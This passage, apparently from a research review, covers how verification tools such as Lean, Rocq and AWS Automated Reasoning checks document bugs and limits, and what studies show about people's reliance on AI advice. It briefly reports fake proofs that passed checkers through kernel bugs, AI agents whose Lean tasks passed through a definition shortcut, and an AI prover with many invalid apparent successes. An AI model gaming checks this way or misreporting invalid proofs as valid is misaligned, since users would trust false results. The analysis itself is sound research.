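| Translation accuracy: the formal statement matches the user's words | Comparison by experts or AI judges | Judges accepted 57.7% of a GPT-5.2 agent's translations of textbook statements |

A soundness bug can leave the user believing something false, while a low success rate or an unstable proof mostly wastes the user's time. For example, the Lean Language Reference describes a bug in the version before Lean 4.33.0 that made the `grind` tactic produce a proof the kernel rejected, so the user lost a proof but was not misled.

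Combining these measures into one score can rank the riskier tool first. In the Arena's late-November results, the checker nanoclo gave the right answer on 244 of 247 tests (98.8%), and lean4lean on 240 (97.2%). But nanoclo accepted two invalid proofs, while lean4lean's only mistakes were rejecting valid ones. lean4lean is therefore the safer choice for checking a suspicious proof. The Arena avoids this problem by ranking checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

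Even a perfect soundness score can't rule out a small failure rate. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows version 4.35.0 of Lean's official kernel getting all 247 tests right. Suppose the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample, and the kernel accepted a share p of all invalid proofs. The chance of it rejecting all 97 would be (1 − p)⁹⁷, which is still 5% when p is about 3%. So the score alone can't rule out a failure rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million random tests.

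Many of the tests also target known bugs, so they aren't random. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records that versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel accepted one of the invalid proofs. A version that fixes every known bug will pass every test, however many unknown bugs it has.

Whether a proof passes can depend on the computer as well as the tool's version. Before Lean 4.33.0, the kernel stopped checking deeply nested proofs when it ran out of a kind of memory whose size varied between machines, so a proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The limit is now a setting that works the same way on every machine.

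### Bug lists, release notes and postmortems

The file *critical-bugs.md* lists serious bugs in the Coq proof assistant, now called Rocq, since version 8.0. The copy released with version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. A typical entry gives the affected versions, a file or report that demonstrates the bug, and the risk of triggering it by accident. It also records whether the bug affects coqchk, the program that rechecks compiled proofs.

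One entry describes a bug in Coq's virtual machine, which speeds up calculations. If a type was defined with more than 256 alternatives, the virtual machine could confuse two of them. Coqchk has no virtual machine, so it did not have the bug. A user can therefore tell that only proofs that combine such a type with the virtual machine need rechecking. But the risk rating is missing or a question mark for 14 of the 49 fixed bugs.

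The unfixed bugs matter most to current users. One affects `Print Assumptions`, the command that lists what a theorem depends on. An author can turn off the check on levels of types, prove `False`, and pass the result to another file through a feature that copies definitions between modules. `Print Assumptions` then reports no assumptions. Coqchk rejects the file, and Coq's developers rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* lists every version up to 9.2.0 as affected. `Print Assumptions` alone is therefore not enough to check a proof from a stranger.

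The Rocq Prover changelog is less informative than the bug list. For version 9.1, it lists several fixes as removing inconsistencies. For version 9.2, released in March 2026, it has only "Fix the detection and treatment of uniform arguments of nested fixpoints". This appears to be the fix for the guard-checker bug described earlier, which allowed a proof of `False`. The public security record for that bug dates from late August. A user of version 9.1 who read the changelog in March could not tell from it that old proofs might need rechecking.

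Some users also have to wait for a fix to reach them. Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026) tracks Rocq's other August vulnerability in Fedora, a version of Linux. Red Hat opened the report on 24 August and closed it on 6 October, after packaging Rocq 9.3.0.

Lean's notices make it clearer whether a bug affects the user. In July, Lean's developers released fixes for two kernel bugs six days apart. According to the Lean Language Reference, the first bug does not affect people who check proofs with comparator, but the second does. According to the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), three further bugs matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

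The same notes are less clear about the bug behind Trail of Bits's fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They list its fixes under "Performance and Robustness" and don't mention that the bug let users prove false theorems. Someone who read only the section on kernel soundness would miss it.

A postmortem explains one failure in more depth. De Moura's postmortem describes how the Collatz "disproof" got past two checkers and what Lean's developers changed afterwards. For instance, their public website for running comparator now uses nanoda by default. But the postmortem has no version numbers, so readers need the release notes to find out whether their copy of Lean has the bug.

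Severity scores add little. VulnCheck gives the same score, 6.8 out of 10, to the Collatz bug (*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*), the guard-checker bug (*Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*) and the `Print Assumptions` bug. The scoring system covers how an attacker reaches a flaw and what kind of damage follows, but it has no field for whether a second checker would catch the false proof, which is what a user of a proof assistant most needs to know.

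### Limitations pages and "soundiness"

Bug lists cover mistakes, but many tools also leave out parts of a programming language on purpose. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015) discusses this practice in static analysers, which examine programs without running them. Suppose a Java program reads the name of a piece of code from a settings file and then runs that code. An analyser that can't see the file has to either assume that any code might run, which produces many false alarms, or ignore the call, which can miss real errors. Most whole-program analysers ignore at least some such features.

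Livshits and colleagues called an analyser "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately treats a few difficult features unsoundly. They proposed that researchers name those features and study how much they matter. The word has caught on in research, though nobody seems to have counted how many tools come with a statement naming their unsound features. Users are more likely to find this information on a page about supported features.

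The documentation for Kani, a bounded checker for Rust, includes a limitations chapter that grades support for each language feature as full, partial or absent. If a program can reach an unsupported feature, Kani normally reports a failure. For concurrent code, however, it only gives a warning and then analyses the tasks as if they ran one after another. A successful check can therefore miss errors that depend on timing, and a user who ignores the warning could rely too much on the result.

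The Verus guide also lists supported Rust features, but its most useful warning is about unverified code calling verified functions. In ordinary Rust, a function marked as safe can't corrupt memory, however other safe code calls it. A Verus function may be safe only if its stated conditions hold, and nothing checks those conditions when unverified code calls it. Kani's chapter mainly covers which programs users can check, while this warning covers what they can do with a program that has passed.

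Users have long asked for such documents. In *Lean trusted base*, Palmskog (2019) asked whether Lean had a list of what its users must trust, like the one on Coq's wiki. Another user referred him to a research paper and an FAQ page. Lean's *Trust* guide now explains what users must trust.

### Model cards

Model cards are a standard format for documenting AI models, and could suit AI systems that write proofs or translate statements. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card describes a model's purpose, the data its developers used, how they tested it and its limits. It also breaks down test results by the groups or conditions that might affect them. One of the original examples, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender.

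For an AI prover, the breakdown could be by area of mathematics and difficulty, with separate figures for valid proofs and proofs that only passed a weak check. A card for DeepSeek's small prover that gave only its success rate on PutnamBench would have hidden that up to 44% of its apparent successes there were invalid.

Model cards are now common. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, displays a model's card on its page if the developer has written one. But Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards from the site and found that developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Proof assistants and solvers don't seem to have adopted the format.

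### Tool qualification in aviation

The standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, along with DO-330 on software tools and DO-333 on formal methods. DO-178C assigns software a level based on the harm a failure could cause, with level A for catastrophic failures. The evidence required for a tool depends on this level and on what could go wrong if the tool made a mistake.

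Suppose a company is writing level A flight-control software and uses a program verifier to show that no calculation overflows. The verifier can't put an error into the software, but it could miss one. The table shows how the company's use of the result changes the required tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the strictest.

| How the company uses the tool | What a mistake could do | Level |
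|---|---|---|
| The verifier replaces manual reviews for overflow | Miss an overflow | TQL-5 |
| The company also cites the result to drop a separate set of tests | Miss an overflow that the tests might have caught | TQL-4 |
| A different tool generates the flight code, and nobody checks its output | Put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 |

For TQL-5, the company mainly has to define what it needs the verifier to do and show that the verifier does it. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements and testing. TQL-1 requires a development process about as strict as the one for level A flight software. The company must also examine how the tool's known problems affect its planned use, which is much easier if the developers publish a good bug list.

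The first two rows describe the same verifier, so "qualified" means little unless the document states what the tool is used for. DO-333 adds that an analysis counts as formal only if its method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The company has to justify the method's soundness and every assumption in the analysis. Formal analysis can replace some tests, but some testing on the aircraft's own computer is still required.

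Few makers of consumer software could afford this process. But they could adopt its central idea by asking which other checks people will skip because of a "verified" result.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. A language model first translates the rules into formal logic, and the company should review the translation. Each time the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same logic, and a logical check determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

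AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The figure appears again in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS does not seem to have explained exactly what it measures. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. Both of these invented results could fit the wording:

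| | 99% of correct answers pass | 99% of answers that pass are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that pass | 792 of 800 | 198 of 800 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 60 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 7% | 1% |

A company that wants to keep wrong answers away from customers would prefer the second system, although it passes only a quarter of the correct answers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025), a paper by Amazon staff, suggests something closer to the second reading. It describes a similar two-stage method and reports "soundness" above 99%, meaning that the method very rarely called an invalid statement valid. It is unclear whether the advertised figure comes from this result. The advertised figure is also "up to" 99%, which makes it a best case and weak evidence of how the feature will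 perform on a particular company's rules.

The documentation is more careful than the announcements. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that accuracy depends on how well a language model translates ordinary language into logic. It also warns that a "VALID" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. In its example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the check may find the statement valid.

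The documentation gives several other limits:

- The feature supports only US English.
- It ignores text unrelated to the rules, so it can't tell whether an answer is off topic.
- It may run out of time or report "TOO_COMPLEX" when rules involve exponents or irrational numbers.
- It returns its findings to the company's software and does not block wrong answers itself.

AWS does help companies measure the translations with a fidelity report, which scores how well the formal rules cover and match the original document and links each rule to the sentences it came from. Companies can also write test questions with known answers. The results would be more informative to a company than the advertised 99%, because the tests use its own rules. People who use the chatbot would still need to know what the company's software does with answers that fail.

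### A failure-mode entry

When someone finds a bug in a tool, its users need to know which of their old results might be wrong. Lean's release notes have a useful format for changes that break proofs. For one change in version 4.33.0, they describe the symptom (tactics such as `simp` stop applying a lemma), a setting that restores the old behaviour, and a lasting fix. An entry for a soundness bug could use a similar format but should also specify which results to recheck.

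The table contains completed entries for two bugs described earlier. Details of the kernel bug come from de Moura, VulnCheck and Lean's release notes, and details of the string bug come from Trail of Bits.

| Field | Kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof" | String bug behind the fake Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Lean accepts a false theorem, and the axiom list shows nothing unusual | Lean accepts a false theorem, but the axiom list includes a name containing `_native` |
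| Cause | The kernel did not check certain unused parameters of nested types | For a one-byte piece at a huge position in a text, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled function returns the whole text |
| Affected versions | Lean before 4.32.2, and 4.33.0-rc1. Lean4lean had the same bug | All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 |
| Results to recheck | Proofs from untrusted authors, and projects that import their packages, even if comparator accepted them | Proofs from untrusted authors that rely on a compiled program |
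| Results that should be safe | Proofs that use only Lean's ordinary commands and trusted packages; proofs that an up-to-date nanoda also accepted | Proofs that depend only on the three standard axioms |
| How to recheck | Run current versions of Lean and nanoda | Run Lean 4.34.0 or later, or replace the compiled calculation with one the kernel can check |

Users can find every proof that could have exploited the string bug by searching axiom lists for both the old and the new names for compiled programs. No such search works for the kernel bug, so users have to decide whose code they trust or recheck everything.

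The entry for the kernel bug is incomplete because none of the published accounts seems to identify the version that introduced it. VulnCheck's range of affected versions starts at 0, which is the cautious assumption. Rocq's bug list has a field for the version that introduced each bug, and filling it in can spare users from rechecking older results.

Published accounts can also disagree about the cause. The title of VulnCheck's advisory gives the cause as mismatched structure projections, which are expressions that extract a field using the wrong type name. De Moura attributes that mistake to nanoda, not to Lean's kernel. His account is more convincing, since he helped fix the bug and the Lean release notes match his account. Someone who read only the advisory might search their proofs for mismatched projections and miss a false proof that put a different error in the unchecked parameter.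 An entry should therefore link to the code that fixed the bug, so readers can confirm the cause.

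## Whether documentation changes how people rely on verified results

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people rely on the same prover or verified program when given different documentation. The closest evidence comes from studies of other security technology and of AI tools whose advice is often wrong.

In a PhD proposal, Carreira (2026), in *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies*, describes a review of 114 studies of how to explain security to users. None of them dealt with formal verification. She plans an experiment that comes close to the missing one, in which people read one of four descriptions of a verified product, such as a messaging app:

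1. It is formally verified.
2. It is "mathematically correct".
3. Certain named components are verified, and the proofs establish certain properties.
4. The same as the third, plus what the proofs do not cover.

True-or-false questions would then distinguish people who think the guarantee covers unverified components from people who think it covers threats the proofs don't address. Carreira planned to collect data in July and August 2026, and no results seem to be public yet. The experiment would measure what people believe and whether they say they would use the product, so it could show whether a scope statement corrects beliefs, but not whether people act on the correction.

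### Teaching people what a technology protects

Carreira's completed work includes two surveys about trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data from other software on the same machine. The 966 participants across both surveys read short explanations that differed in technical language, how they introduced the technology and whether they named the attacks it prevents.

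In the first survey, participants correctly answered 86.5% of true-or-false questions about what the technology protects, but only 71.5% of those about its limits, such as misuse by staff who are allowed to see the data. Good wording improved answers about protection. In one medical scenario, plain language multiplied the odds of a correct answer about access to data by 8.5, and naming the attacks multiplied the odds of a correct answer about malware by 3.7. No wording significantly improved answers to any of the scenario's five questions about limits, and describing the technology as hardware made answers to one of them worse.

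The second survey added a page of frequently asked questions, which 77% of participants opened even when it was hidden at first. The page improved participants' answers about what the technology does but sometimes worsened their answers about its limits. A longer description of a verified program could have the same effect if most of it explains what the proof achieves.

Better understanding didn't make people more willing to use the technology. In the first survey, 20% to 22% were "definitely willing" whichever explanation they read. Carreira attributes this to worries that the technology can't address, such as how long an organisation keeps data. If she is right, willingness is a poor measure of whether documentation worked. Someone who fears that a company will sell their data may understand that a processor hides it from malware and still have no reason to use the technology.

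In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 master's students each solved one Dafny problem with ChatGPT and another without it. They averaged 17.4 out of 20 with it and 9.4 without. Seven students trusted ChatGPT's answers and seven did not, but their trust did not correspond to their scores. Two of those who trusted it pointed out that Dafny could check its suggestions. However, Dafny cannot check whether a specification is the right one, and students using ChatGPT did worse on tasks where they also had to write the specification (15.3 on average, against 19.5 on the others).

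### Measuring acceptance and rejection separately

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate measures of how well people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. To calculate them, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again.

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches to the right answer) / (cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right)

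Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person keeps the right answer) / (cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong)

A "verified" badge works like advice to use a program. In the invented data below, three groups of developers each judge the same 100 programs, all of which carry the same badge. Sixty are suitable for the planned use, and the other 40 have proofs of properties the developers don't need.

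| | Badge only | Badge and long general warning | Badge and short scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, doubted at first: accepted in the end | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable, doubted at first: still rejected | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Suitable, accepted at first: still accepted | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Unsuitable, accepted at first: rejected in the end | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
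| **Relative AI reliance** (first row) | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| **Relative self-reliance** (second row) | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| **Share of all suitable programs accepted** | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| **Share of all unsuitable programs rejected** | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| **Right decisions out of 100** | 64 | 60 | 78 |

The warning raises relative self-reliance as much as the scope statement does, but it also discourages developers from using suitable programs, and they make fewer correct decisions than they do with the badge alone.

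The two measures exclude the third and fourth rows, where the developer agreed with the badge from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision, and marks the four with initial agreement as "N/A" for these measures. They are left out because agreement may be a coincidence rather than reliance on the advice. With verified software, though, the fourth row includes a likely mistake, in which a developer assumes that a proof covers the whole program, sees the badge and looks no further. A study of documentation should therefore also report acceptance and rejection rates for all programs.

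### Warnings and stated limitations in AI tools

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used measures of this kind to test three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time. The table covers the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

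| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a sentence reminding the reader to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With the model's uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the reminder improved both figures. Bo and colleagues combined these figures into a ratio, and the reminder's effect on it was statistically significant (p = 0.04). No method improved the ratio for the jars. The study tested three methods on two tasks, so a single result at that level could easily be due to chance. On the logic questions, participants overall gained more confidence when they wrongly followed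 or wrongly ignored the advice than when they chose correctly. But among people who saw the reminder and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

A general reminder gives no information about where a tool fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a more specific statement with 418 people in the UK who rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group first learned that rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the system's answer. This group rated individual assessments differently from people who saw no examples, but its overall trust in the system did not differ once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions made little difference.

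Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductory information they were given. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust ratings for individual assessments matched the system's actual performance, and the information added about 3%. But the 31% figure could be large even if people ignored the quality of the assessments. If everyone rates their trust at 70%, the ratings will match the system's accuracy in a set where it is 70% accurate and be 20 points too high in a set where it is 50% accurate. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the information added about 5%. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so it is unsurprising that their calibration did not improve with practice.

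Some evidence suggests that guidance can change behaviour. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure AI-written code, although developers often failed to check the output properly. It does not mention whether they also rejected secure code more often.

In the closest experiment on model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and tracked weekly downloads. Downloads can't show whether people used the models appropriately, and a card that disclosed a serious flaw ought to reduce downloads.

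### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Earlier research mostly found that explanations make advice more persuasive. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer's study, explanations affected how often people switched to correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance but reduced relative self-reliance.

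*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports much the same result from an experiment that asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave each person an overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw the system's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

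| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Decisions improved because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right, but people did not get better at spotting its mistakes. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have cut the share of correct decisions by about four percentage points. Even the best group made fewer correct decisions than someone who always followed the advice, which would have been right 75% of the time.

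Researchers have tried many methods besides explanations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classified the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or not explicit in six. The more successful methods included "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first.

### When checking is worth the cost

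One explanation for these mixed results is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments showed that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this idea to reviewing AI-written code, but acknowledges that the research it draws on did not test the review screens it proposes.

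The idea fits a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a result contains an error that matters to the user, s the share of such errors that a check would catch, L the loss from an error and c the cost of the check. The user should check further if

p × s × L > c

The left side is the average loss that checking prevents. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend 10 hours comparing a verified library's specification with what their product needs. They estimate a 5% chance of an error that would take 200 hours to repair, and they expect to catch half of such errors. Checking would save 5 hours on average, so it isn't worth spending 10. The invented figures below show how documentation could change each term.

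| What the documentation adds | p | s | L (hours) | c (hours) | Average saving (hours) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 50% | 200 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Evidence that 20% of similar specifications had errors | 20% | 50% | 200 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Evidence of a careful outside review | 1% | 50% | 200 | 10 | 1 | No |
| A list of the conditions that users most often miss | 5% | 90% | 200 | 10 | 9 | No |
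| A notice that an error could permanently destroy data | 5% | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| The specification and its definitions on one page | 5% | 50% | 200 | 1 | 5 | Yes |

Documentation can be useful without making people more suspicious. The outside review gives the developer a good reason to skip the check, and the single page makes checking worthwhile without changing the developer's opinion of the library. The list of conditions changes nothing by itself, but a single page that included it would save an average of 9 hours for 1 hour of work.

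The effort needed to check a result may be the easiest factor to improve. Developers in Wang, Cheng and colleagues' 2024 study, *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, said they valued AI coding tools for practical benefits such as saving time, and one warned that extra time spent verifying suggestions could erode trust.

### How documentation can fail

Documentation can't help people who don't read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, were surprised to find that many participants spent little time on the explanations in their study. The rule for checking suggests one reason, which is that reading can take more time than it is expected to save. A developer who sees a 1% chance of a 200-hour loss shouldn't spend more than two hours reading a record, even if it would reveal every error. That developer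 would skip a record that takes three hours to read, but would find a five-minute summary worth reading.

The reader of documentation is sometimes an AI system. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether AI assistants look for signs that research software is trustworthy. The assistants checked at all in only 8 of 1,344 trials (0.6%) when such signs were present, and in none of 384 when they were absent. If an assistant chooses which verified library to install, even a good scope statement may have no effect. An automatic test, such as comparator's rejection of unapproved axioms, works even if nobody reads about it.

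Warnings can also make people doubt sound results. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words, the share of people who fully adopted a helpful estimate of the beans fell from 47% to 30%. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlighting. Nobody seems to have tested whether a long disclaimer does more harm than a short one. The successful reminder was a single sentence, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore it over time. For a theorem, a long list of possible failures, from a processor fault to an inconsistency in set theory, might make remote risks seem as serious as a definition nobody has read.

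Documentation can also fail in the opposite way, by reassuring people merely because it is there. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), an experienced developer described how a confidently worded summary had dissuaded them from a careful review. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an experiment with 68 people, found that wording that expressed certainty increased people's trust in a language model's answers and their confidence in their decisions.

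This kind of reassurance can lose developers time. Suppose the chance of a specification error is really 20%, but an impressive record makes the developer in the earlier example think it is 1%. They expect the 10-hour check to save only 1 hour, so they skip it. The check would actually save 20 hours on average, so skipping it loses them a net 10 hours.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. People still followed its advice more when they could see that the verdicts agreed, and seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. This suggests a risk for proof records, which might list four proof checkers that all accepted a theorem. The checkers' agreement is good evidence that the proof is valid, but no evidence that the formal statement means what the reader thinks. Putting "nobody outside the project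 has read the definitions" beside the list might reduce this risk.

### How far the findings apply to proofs

In the experiments with logic questions and cars, the AI's advice was wrong 50% and 25% of the time. Proof checkers accept invalid proofs far less often, at least when nobody is trying to fool them, so a general warning that "this result may be wrong" would draw attention to the wrong risk. Errors in what a theorem says are much more common in AI-written formalizations:

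- *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.
- Experts who reviewed the output of *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that formalizes whole research papers, found 21 unfaithful statements spread over 7 of 20 papers. Lean had accepted complete proofs of all of them.
- Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents for which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition.

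These rates are close to the error rates in the AI experiments, so the findings about over-reliance may well apply to fidelity and scope too.

Under the rule for checking, reading a theorem's statement is worth far more than running a second checker. Suppose a mathematician plans to spend 100 hours building on an AI-formalized theorem, and that an error would waste all of it. If 19% of such statements are unfaithful and careful reading catches 80% of them, reading the statement saves about 15 hours on average. If a checker accepts one invalid proof in a million, running a perfect second checker saves about a third of a second. The 15-hour estimate is probably too high for most theorems, since many changes of meaning would be harmless.

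Users of verified software also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes. Suppose 5% of the verified results a developer uses don't cover what the developer thinks they cover, and only one in ten of these errors causes visible trouble. After 50 results, the developer has a 78% chance of having seen no problem (0.995⁵⁰), and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that their way of reading such results is safe. Documentation matters more when users learn so little from experience, but they also have less reason to read it when they rarely see trouble.

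The participants also differ from the mathematicians and engineers who use verification tools. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Mathematicians and engineers have more to lose from a mistake and are better at finding one. Experienced people don't always check carefully, as the developer who skipped a careful review shows, but experts may get more out of a detailed record than these participants would.

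Some scope errors should also be easier to avoid than bad advice about a car. Someone judging a car's price has to weigh conflicting evidence, and an explanation may only make one side sound better. A developer who wants to know whether a proof covers the ARM version of a library only needs to find one line in its documentation. But deciding whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe the finite simple groups correctly takes expert judgment, and other readers can at most learn from a record who has done it.
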